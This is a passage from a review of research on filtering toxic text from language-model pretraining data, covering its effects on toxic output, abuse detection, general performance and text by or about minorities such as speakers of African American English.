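Welbl and colleagues also scored the output with a second classifier that had played no part in filtering the corpus, which allows a partial check. Perspective's correlation with human ratings was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.30 for the most heavily filtered one, while the second classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. That is what one would expect if filtering with Perspective had made Perspective a less reliable measure of the output's toxicity. But when the researchers used the second classifier to screen the unfiltered model's output, that classifier's correlation rose slightly, to 0.62, and Perspective's fell to 0.35, so using the same classifier for filtering and scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

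Some recent work still uses the same classifier to prepare the training data and to grade the model. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite hateful sentences instead of deleting them, and used the open classifier Detoxify to help choose the best rewrites. They fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on the result and graded those models with Detoxify. The toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, fell from 0.42 to 0.18, but some of that fall may come from the model writing abuse that Detoxify fails to detect.

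### A filter independent of the test

Ngo and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting documents with a language model and trigger phrases, and using Perspective only to grade the output. Their test models had 355 million parameters. The table shows each model's maximum toxicity, based on 5,000 generated texts, and its results on two standard tests of language modelling. One, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The other is perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

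| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 67.99% | 41.26 |
| Filtered with a word blocklist | 0.88 | 62.19% | 46.68 |
| Filtered with the blocklist and trigger phrases | 0.78 | 67.54% | 43.49 |
| Blocklist only, then fine-tuning on the fully filtered data | 0.80 | 61.89% | 47.65 |

Compared with no filtering, the full filter lowered maximum toxicity by 0.15, but it also lowered accuracy by half a point and raised perplexity by about two points. The blocklist alone reduced toxicity less and harmed performance more. Fine-tuning an existing model on the filtered data reduced toxicity almost as much as training a new one, but did not recover the accuracy lost to the blocklist.

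The model trained after trigger-phrase filtering scored five points higher on LAMBADA than the blocklist model, which is odd because the trigger phrases only removed more text from a corpus the blocklist had already reduced. Ngo and colleagues think the smaller corpus was of higher quality, but chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gap. The toxicity figures also look noisy. Filtering with just one of the four trigger phrases gave a maximum toxicity of 0.75, lower than the 0.78 for all four. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little, although the fall from 0.93 to 0.78 is much larger.

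Ngo and colleagues suspected that the filtered models did worse partly because the benchmarks contain abuse. They found blocklisted words in 2.3% of the examples in the One Billion Word Benchmark. They then removed such examples and tested two smaller models. The model trained on unfiltered text still did better, with a perplexity of 85.69 against 94.31 for the filtered one, so abuse in the benchmark does not seem to explain the gap.

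### Newer experiments and post-trained models

Nearly all of these results come from base models that are small by today's standards, while most people now use much larger, post-trained models. Few studies have tested removal on these, and the closest recent experiments use models with under two billion parameters.

The most direct comparison is in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took OLMo 1B, an open model with a heavily filtered corpus, shortly before the end of its pretraining and finished training copies of it on different data. One copy received the original data. In a second, Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter replaced about 5% of the remaining text. The second copy wrote significantly more toxic text than the others, including a third that received only the non-toxic sentences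 from Reddit, so Reddit's general style does not explain the difference. The copy with the original data wrote the least toxic text but was also the worst at recognising abuse. This trade-off between writing little abuse and recognising it remained after the models were trained on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) measured social bias, rather than toxic output, in very small models. Deleting every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the corpus, significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. As a control, deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the benefit.

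Two studies of post-trained models give less encouraging results, but they measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* tested models of 1.7 billion parameters that had been post-trained and then fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8%. The paper suggests that a model does not learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any.

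Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of four under ordinary sampling. The other three had received rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals during pretraining, so the comparison does not show whether removing harmful text is worse than leaving it unaltered. Complying with a harmful request also differs from using toxic wording, since a model can politely explain how to commit fraud.

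Removal has had more lasting effects on dangerous knowledge than on toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and found that the resulting models lacked the knowledge and that it was hard to restore later. The paper asks why filtering seems to give durable protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. One plausible reason is that a model cannot easily reconstruct a laboratory procedure it has never read, but it can write an insult with words that appear in almost any corpus.

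## What removal costs in recognising abuse and in general performance

A filter that makes a model less likely to write abuse may also make it worse at recognising abuse or at unrelated tasks. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured all three effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age of the corpus, its sources or the filter applied to it.

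### How the experiment worked

The researchers used the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, research papers, court filings and computer code, and a version of C4 that had not been filtered with its makers' word list. They scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective and trained a separate model for each of five cutoffs, deleting every document that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They trained another model on the documents that C4's word list would have kept. For C4 they also tried an inverse toxicity filter, which deletes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

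Every model went through the same number of training steps, about 185 billion tokens in all. A model with a smaller corpus therefore got as much training as the others, but on less varied text. The researchers then tested each model in three ways:

- For toxic generation, they used RealToxicityPrompts and a second set of prompts that mention a gender, race or religion.
- For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned the model on labelled examples and measured how well it ranked new ones, which amounts to how often it scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The examples came from ToxiGen, from Social Bias Frames, which covers implied stereotypes, and from two rounds of DynaHate, whose examples are designed to mislead classifiers.
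- For general performance, they fine-tuned the model on one set of questions and tested it on 27 sets, covering subjects such as science and common sense.

### Less abuse written, less abuse recognised

The table gives the results for C4. The last two columns show the average percentage change from the unfiltered model. (The question-answering figures come from the version that Longpre and colleagues published in 2024.)

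| Documents deleted | Share of C4 left | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | 0.50 | 0.88 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| None | 100% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.81 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
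| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 0.35 | 0.71 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 0.30 | 0.65 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.55 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | 0.32 | 0.75 | −1.8 | not reported |

Stricter filtering lowered both toxic generation and toxicity identification. The strictest filter more than halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts and lowered identification by an average of 5.2%, but the drop varied widely between tests. On the last round of DynaHate, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 out of 100, so the model ranked about 24% of pairs wrongly instead of 16%. On ToxiGen, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. This smaller drop may seem surprising because ToxiGen tests implicit hate, but perhaps the models learned most of what they needed for that test from fine-tuning on its large set of machine-written statements.

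Results on the Pile were similar. Deleting all text with a toxicity score above 0.5 removed 19% of the data, lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.35 and reduced performance at identifying toxicity by 1.6%. With a threshold of 0.3, identification performance fell by 2.7%.

Most of these differences are small, and Longpre and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run per corpus. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 include Social Bias Frames scores of 91.2 and 93.1, so a change of 1% on a single test means little. The overall pattern is more convincing, because identification got worse at every step from the mildest filter to the strictest, on both corpora. This pattern also doesn't depend on Perspective's scores, because the identification tests have their own labels. The fall in toxic generation does, because the researchers used Perspective both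 to filter the text and to grade the output.

The mildest filter's results are discouraging for a developer who wants to remove only the worst text. Deleting documents scoring above 0.95 barely changed toxic generation on C4 and lowered toxicity identification by 0.7%, though that loss could be due to chance.

The table shows that Longpre and colleagues found 24% of C4 scored above 0.5, but earlier work by Welbl and colleagues put the share at 0.6%. The word list explains part of the gap, because it had already removed pages from the version of C4 that Welbl and colleagues used. But the list removes only 21% of the text. Even if all of that text and 0.6% of the rest scored above 0.5, the total would be about 22%. The two groups must also have scored or counted documents differently, so a threshold of 0.5 was a much stricter filter for Longpre and colleagues. A filter that removes a quarter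 of web text is also bound to remove a lot of harmless writing.

### Removing the least toxic text

The inverse filter produced the best score of all the toxicity filters on each of the four identification tests. It also improved question answering, even though the model had less text to learn from. But it made the model more likely to produce abuse, raising the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.42 to 0.50. Longpre and colleagues recommend such a filter to anyone whose main aim is to recognise toxic text.

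Why it worked is unclear. The filter deleted 8% of C4, which raised the share of text scoring above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%, a small change in the model's exposure to abuse. The lowest-scoring documents may have been less useful, perhaps because many were formulaic, and the gain in question answering fits that explanation. If so, part of the benefit came from removing less useful text and had little to do with toxicity.

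### Quality filters and the case of books

Developers also filter for quality, usually with a classifier that compares each web page with text they consider good. Longpre and colleagues used the classifier Google used for its PaLM and GLaM models. It favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, scoring the best pages near 0 and the worst near 1.

| Documents deleted | Share of C4 left | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Identification | Question answering |
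|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-quality pages (inverse filter) | 73% | 0.44 | −0.9 | −3.3 |
| None | 100% | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.975 | 91% | 0.46 | −0.1 | +2.7 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 84% | 0.44 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 73% | 0.45 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 46% | 0.45 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

Quality filtering improved question answering at every threshold, and identification at all but the mildest. Even the model that had lost more than half of C4 did better than the unfiltered one. But the filtered models also wrote somewhat more toxic text, which surprised the researchers. (One caption in the paper says that quality filtering made identification worse, but the figures under it show the opposite.)

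The result is less strange given what the classifier removes. Low-quality pages, such as advertisements, repetitive text and unreadable text, are about as toxic as high-quality pages, so deleting them does not remove the abuse from the corpus.

Quality and toxicity are separate properties, and books are the clearest example. In the Pile, books score almost twice the average for quality, since they consist of well-edited sentences. They also score 3.5 times the average for toxicity and more than 4 times for profanity and sexual content, because novels contain swearing and erotic scenes. Wikipedia scores three times the average for quality and about half the average for profanity. A developer who takes good prose from books will therefore get more strong language than one who takes it from an encyclopedia. Length may exaggerate the difference, since books are more than five times as long as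 the average document in the Pile and some scoring methods penalise long texts.

This does not fully explain why the models became more toxic. If better text led to more abuse, the inverse quality filter, which deleted the best pages, should have reduced toxic generation, but it raised it too. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score leaves out something important. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Most of the reported average rise of 7% to 11% comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion. On those, the share of toxic continuations rose from 3.4% to between 3.8% and 4.3%, with margins of error of 0.6 to 0.8 points, and the paper's other set of results for unfiltered C4 gives 3.9%. The rise on non-toxic prompts, from 0.42 to about 0.45, is probably a better guide.

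The quality results also weaken the case for the inverse toxicity filter. The model trained with the strictest quality filter had an average identification score of 90.3, compared with 90.1 for the model trained with the inverse toxicity filter, and it generated less abuse than that model. A developer who wants a model that recognises toxic text may do as well by removing low-quality text.

### Less text, or less text of this kind

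Toxicity filtering could harm a model because it leaves less text to train on, or because the text it removes teaches something that other text does not. A developer can make up for the first loss by collecting more clean pages, but that will not help with the second.

The amount of text left after filtering cannot alone explain the results on C4. Three of the filters each left between 73% and 76% of the text, but toxicity identification rose by 1.2% after the quality filter and fell by 0.9% after the inverse quality filter and by 1.8% after the toxicity filter.

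Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile with one source left out at a time. Leaving out code and mathematics removed 19% of the text and did not reduce identification (+0.2%). The toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.5 also removed 19%, but identification fell by 1.6%. Leaving out books lowered it by 1.3%, and leaving out the web pages that Reddit users had linked to lowered it by 1.5%, although each source made up only 7% of the corpus. These two sources had the highest concentrations of text that Perspective rates as toxic. It seems fairly clear that identification depends on the kind of text a model is trained on.

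The experiment cannot isolate the contribution of abuse itself. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average and of higher quality than those with low scores. They must also have included many harmless pages about groups that are often targets of hate, since classifiers tend to flag such pages. A model needs these pages to learn the difference between a statement about a group and an attack on it, so losing them could harm its ability to identify abuse as much as losing the abuse itself.

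The cause of the loss in question answering is less clear. Longpre and colleagues say the smaller amount of text may be responsible, but checking this would require deleting the same amount of text at random and comparing the results, which they did not do. The control with harmless sentences in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, described earlier, supports this explanation. However, its corpus had only 100 million words, so each sentence mattered more than in C4, and its tests covered grammar and basic knowledge of the world, not recognising abuse.

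### OPT-175B and unmoderated social media

The experiments above used small models. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence from a much larger one, OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Its training corpus of about 180 billion tokens included a large collection of Reddit conversations. The paper compares the model with Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to paying users.

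In one test, models judged whether English statements were racist or sexist. They were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| What the prompt contained | Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| One example | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Several examples, yes or no answer | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Several examples, answer of racist, sexist or neither | 0.672 | 0.812 |

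OPT-175B did better in every version of the test. It also wrote more toxic text than Davinci or PaLM in response to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on abuse in unmoderated social media made the model better at both detecting and producing it. They add that whether this is desirable depends on how people use the model.

That is the same trade-off as in the filtering experiments, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Different companies built the two models and trained them on different corpora. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that OpenAI may have added safety controls to Davinci that affected its answers. Davinci's score of 0.354 also looks wrong, because a model should not do much worse with several examples than with none. Without that row, OPT-175B's advantage ranges from 0.04 to 0.14. Social media also cannot fully explain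 the toxic output. According to Longpre and colleagues, forum posts, social media and other conversations made up half of PaLM's corpus, and PaLM wrote less toxic text than OPT-175B.

### How much low-quality text a model can tolerate

Some recent work questions whether developers should filter web text at all. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* which corpus would give the best model if computing power were no constraint. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter removed documents with too few common English words and kept 50% of the sample. The strictest reproduced a complete modern filtering process and kept 2%.

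They then trained models of different sizes on each version, for different lengths of time and with many passes over the same text. For each version, they took the lowest loss that any model achieved on three other collections of documents. Loss is lower when a model predicts text better.

The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more, if trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on text from any of the five filters. Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the training data. Documents with their words in random order made small models worse, but most amounts eventually improved the model with 330 million parameters. They suggest that a model can still learn from a shuffled document which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". The models learned almost nothing from strings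 of random letters, but these barely harmed the larger models.

This is consistent with the finding that quality filters help. Longpre and colleagues trained models of one size on a large corpus, and the amount of training needed before an unfiltered corpus gives better results than a filtered one grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, training without the filter would start to give better results at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They extrapolated this estimate from far smaller experiments.

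None of the five filters targeted toxicity, and Mohri and colleagues did not measure toxic output or the ability to recognise abuse. Their explanation of why models tolerate junk also does not carry over to abuse. They argue that a large model can learn to keep junk apart from useful text, and that the real danger is text that gives the wrong continuation, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". Suppose that a share *p* of the relevant text gives the right continuation, and that a filter keeps wrong text *r* times as often as right text. In their simplified model, filtering raises the probability of the right continuation from *p* to

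*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

If half the text is right and the filter keeps wrong text a fifth as often as right text, the share of kept text that is right rises from 50% to 83%. If 95% is already right, the share rises only to 99%, so there is little to gain. In a small check with a language model, Common Crawl documents that supported the right answers to exam questions far outnumbered those that contradicted them.

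Toxic text is not wrong in this sense, because an insult may be exactly what a person would have written after a hostile opening, and a model that predicts it has a lower loss. A model trained on abuse could therefore have a low loss and still write a great deal of abuse. The study does suggest that, with enough computing power, deleting text of any kind may reduce general performance somewhat. If toxic documents are only a few per cent of a corpus, the reduction is probably small.

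### Whether the loss matters for current models

No published experiment seems to have compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a model as large as those most people now use. Recent evidence from small models is mixed. The experiment with OLMo 1B described earlier found the same trade-off as Longpre and colleagues, but in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, adding text from the forum 4chan left detection on ToxiGen and general performance roughly unchanged. Those models answered only about 32% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, so they may have been too weak to show a difference.

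A model may not need to know a subject to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models scored around chance on medical exams, but when trained to refuse medical questions, they learned to do so better than a model trained on the medical text.

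Recognising abuse is probably harder than recognising a medical question. A medical question can usually be identified by its subject, whereas a hateful statement about a religion and a harmless one share both subject and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that models may need to have seen harmful behaviour to resist it, but that this applies to tendencies such as toxicity and not to precise knowledge. This is still speculation, although it fits the results so far.

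For a chatbot with other safeguards, a loss of 1% or 2% in identifying toxic text may be barely noticeable. It matters more to a developer adapting the model for content moderation, where every error leaves abuse up or takes a harmless post down. Fine-tuning reduces the problem but may not remove it, since Longpre and colleagues still found losses after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples. They therefore advise developers to preserve the model's ability to identify toxic text during pretraining and to deal with toxic output later.

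A developer could also filter the main corpus and use the abusive text to build a separate detector. One such detector is HateBERT, which *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes as the language model BERT trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The detector can screen text, but it does not make the main model any better at recognising abuse, and the developer still has to collect and store the text that the filter was meant to remove.

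## Whose language is removed along with the abuse

A loss of 1% or 2%, averaged over all text, can hide a much larger loss for particular groups. Toxicity filters make many of their mistakes on text by or about minorities, who are also frequent targets of the abuse that developers want to remove. Filtering may therefore spare these groups some abuse but also make models worse at understanding them.

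### How harmless words come to look toxic

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace the problem to the comments that classifiers learn from. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in toxic comments. The people who label the comments are also often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for rudeness. Many Black Americans use this variety of English, which has its own grammar. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, illustrate that grammar with "He be driving", for something a person does regularly, and "He at home", without a verb.

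Suppose a tenth of the training comments are toxic, and "gay" appears in 6% of those but only 1% of the rest. In 1,000 comments, the word then appears in 6 toxic ones and 9 harmless ones. This means 40% of comments with the word are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments, so a classifier will learn to raise its toxicity score whenever the word appears. With a strict threshold of 0.3, that one word could be enough to get a harmless page deleted.

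### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use slurs for that group among themselves, as a joke or as a sign of solidarity or pride. Linguists call this reclamation, and "queer" is probably the most successful example. A filter that responds to vocabulary can't distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a toxicity classifier ranked tweets by drag queens as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

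To test language models on such text, Dorn and colleagues took 109 tweets containing slurs by non-binary people and made eight versions of each, every one with a different slur. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each version would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if not. Five language models then judged the same texts. They did worst where the wording suggested that the author belonged to the group, with an F1 of at most 0.24 out of 1. Telling the models who the author was and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little.

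These results probably exaggerate how often models fail. The researchers had chosen tweets that the classifier Detoxify scored as highly toxic, and F1 tends to be low when few of the texts are really harmful. If 5 texts in 100 are harmful and a model flags those 5 and 30 others, its F1 is only 0.25, although it caught every harmful text. Even so, a corpus filter that performed this way would delete 30 harmless texts to remove 5 harmful ones.

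In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities whether they would report posts containing a slur, first imagining that the author belonged to their community and then that the author was an outsider. They compared the share of annotators who would report each post with Perspective's identity-attack score. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author, so Perspective scored these posts much as if outsiders had written them all. Every post with that word scored at least 0.40. For the other two slurs, the gap changed little with the imagined author. The study had only 21 annotators and 100 posts per slur.

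### What C4's word list removed

The best-known measurements concern Shutterstock's word list, which C4's makers used to filter out pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared C4 with a version made without the list. It sorted pages by variety of English with a statistical model built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Pages classed as African American English made up 0.07% of those that remained.

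The 42% is less reliable than it looks because the model often misclassifies pages. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American English, all with a background in linguistics, read texts from C4 that the same model had assigned to their dialect. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. The share fell as the probability assigned by the model rose, from 45% of texts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 to 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The 42% therefore partly reflects how often pages of that kind were removed.

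Other results from Deas and colleagues do support the original finding. They used a separate program to detect 17 grammatical features of the dialect and found that the list had made all of them rarer. Without the list, the most common feature was the missing verb in "He at home", which became far less common when the list was applied. The problem extends beyond word lists. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

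*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports how strongly mentions of sexual minorities are associated with removal, but not how often text about them is removed. Its measure is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often a mention and a removal occur together than they would by chance. Of 22 kinds of mention, those of sexual orientations such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual" had the strongest association with removal. The researchers also read a sample of 50 documents. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were inoffensive or non-sexual, and of those mentioning "gay", 36% were. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the text the list removed here was therefore the kind its users wanted to remove, but a large minority was not.

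### What the models lose

Xu and colleagues tested whether such biases carry over into a model. They detoxified a version of GPT-2 in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, two methods of steering the model as it writes (PPLM, described earlier, and GeDi), and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. All four rely on toxicity labels, as most corpus filters do, though none of them filters a pretraining corpus. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities.

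To test dialect, Xu and colleagues used tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in White-aligned English, so a difference in subject cannot explain the results. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. Under the strongest GeDi setting plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the gap also widened with stronger detoxification under the other methods. When crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 tweets, all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject after a prompt in African American English. Xu and colleagues warn that people who speak the dialect may have to write differently to be understood.

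Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern after filtering C4 itself. Their model trained on unfiltered data predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with a loss of 3.412 for men and 3.414 for women. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, the model trained on unfiltered data did best on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most for that group. Tweets in African American English had a higher loss than White-aligned tweets before filtering (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

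A small rise in loss can hide a severe bias, as Welbl and colleagues show for programs that screen a model's output. If a screen lets through at least a share *ε* of any kind of text, the probability of a text of *n* tokens falls to no less than *ε* times its former value. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, averaged over tokens, so it can rise by at most

−(ln *ε*) / *n*

per token. Imagine a screen that blocks 99 in 100 texts about female actors. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.046, which hardly registers next to a loss of 3.4, yet users would almost never see such a text. A large difference in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one is no proof of fairness.

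### Which people the filters remove

Filtering also affects which people appear in a model's training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters over text from Common Crawl. They matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin, then counted how many mentions each filter removed. They compared Western people with "post-colonial" people, a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions, two thirds of which were of Western men.

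| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
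| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. In most cases, the slur list and the classifiers also affected women more than men, while the two quality filters affected men more. Origin made less difference than gender, though Shutterstock's list removed more mentions of Western people than of others.

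Filtering with Shutterstock's list has little effect on the balance of the corpus. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and, on these figures, 21.2% afterwards. The quality filter based on OpenWebText would raise their share to about 25%. Most of the imbalance was therefore already in the web text. However, Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, whereas C4's filter deleted whole pages, so the losses in C4 may have been larger.

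The filters also disproportionately removed text about women in certain occupations. Among Western women, pornographic actors were removed most often, although that occupation was not among the five most common in the samples. "Model" was among the five most removed occupations for post-colonial women. For men, the removed occupations largely matched those in the original text. A filter for sexual content should cause some of this difference. The study covers only people well known enough to appear in the database, so it cannot show what happens to text about everyone else.

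### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit from June 2026, covers general mentions such as "transgender" or "woman" as well as names. It ran Common Crawl sentences through four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. The table gives the share of sentences in each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
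|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

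Shutterstock's list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people at least about 1.5 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, but the other three filters did not. The rates look high because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. They indicate which systems flag which groups more often, but not how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be deleted.

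The filters also missed text. MD-Judge marked 2,948 of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, about 1.1%, as harmful in its category for toxicity and unfair representation. Nobody checked all the marked sentences, and guardrails like MD-Judge make mistakes too.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a review that praised two film characters and described one of them with a reclaimed slur for lesbians. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the 88.5% is not an error rate for filters on the web. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, which is a different question from whether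 it is toxic.

The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they wanted to keep most sentences, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Some of their reasons also conflicted. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as goods, and 22 for retention because removal would make sex workers less visible. Both groups include advertisements.

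The figures by region are the weakest part of the audit. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% may reflect many near-identical sentences from a few sites. The whole regional analysis used fewer than 10,000 sentences, and seven of the seventeen regions had too few to analyse (under 50).

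### Hate that stays in the corpus harms the same groups

Supporters of filtering can reply that minorities suffer most from the abuse it prevents. In human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues, toxicity fell after the heaviest filtering from 0.11 to 0.02 for continuations of tweets in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for continuations of White-aligned tweets. With only 100 texts per condition, the ratings cannot show which group gained more, but they suggest that speakers of both dialects encountered less abuse. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced social bias in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*.

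Text in a minority's dialect can itself do harm. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to write and may reinforce stereotypes. This figure is rough, because their annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model should not write reclaimed slurs, since a model does not belong to any group. That is a reason to control a model's output, but the model may still need such words in its training data to understand the people who use them.

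Deleting abusive words leaves subtler prejudice in place. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* counted the positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned certain ethnic groups. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% were positive near "Arab". A question-answering model pretrained on C4 was biased in the same direction, though the paper did not show that the text caused the bias. The gap was 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. Ordinary journalism can evidently contribute to such a gap, and toxicity filters are not designed to remove it.

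The reply is a good argument for removing text that attacks minorities, but not for using a filter that also deletes a large part of their ordinary writing. Whether filtering is justified therefore depends largely on how far developers can reduce these errors.

### Checking filters, reading context and reweighting

Developers can test a filter on different dialects before using it. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention Dolma's developers as a rare team that did. Paired tweets like those Xu and colleagues used would suit this test, because a fair filter should treat both versions alike. Native speakers need to check the text, because the automatic dialect model was often wrong. If the filter fails, the developer can raise its threshold, drop words from its word list or retrain the classifier.

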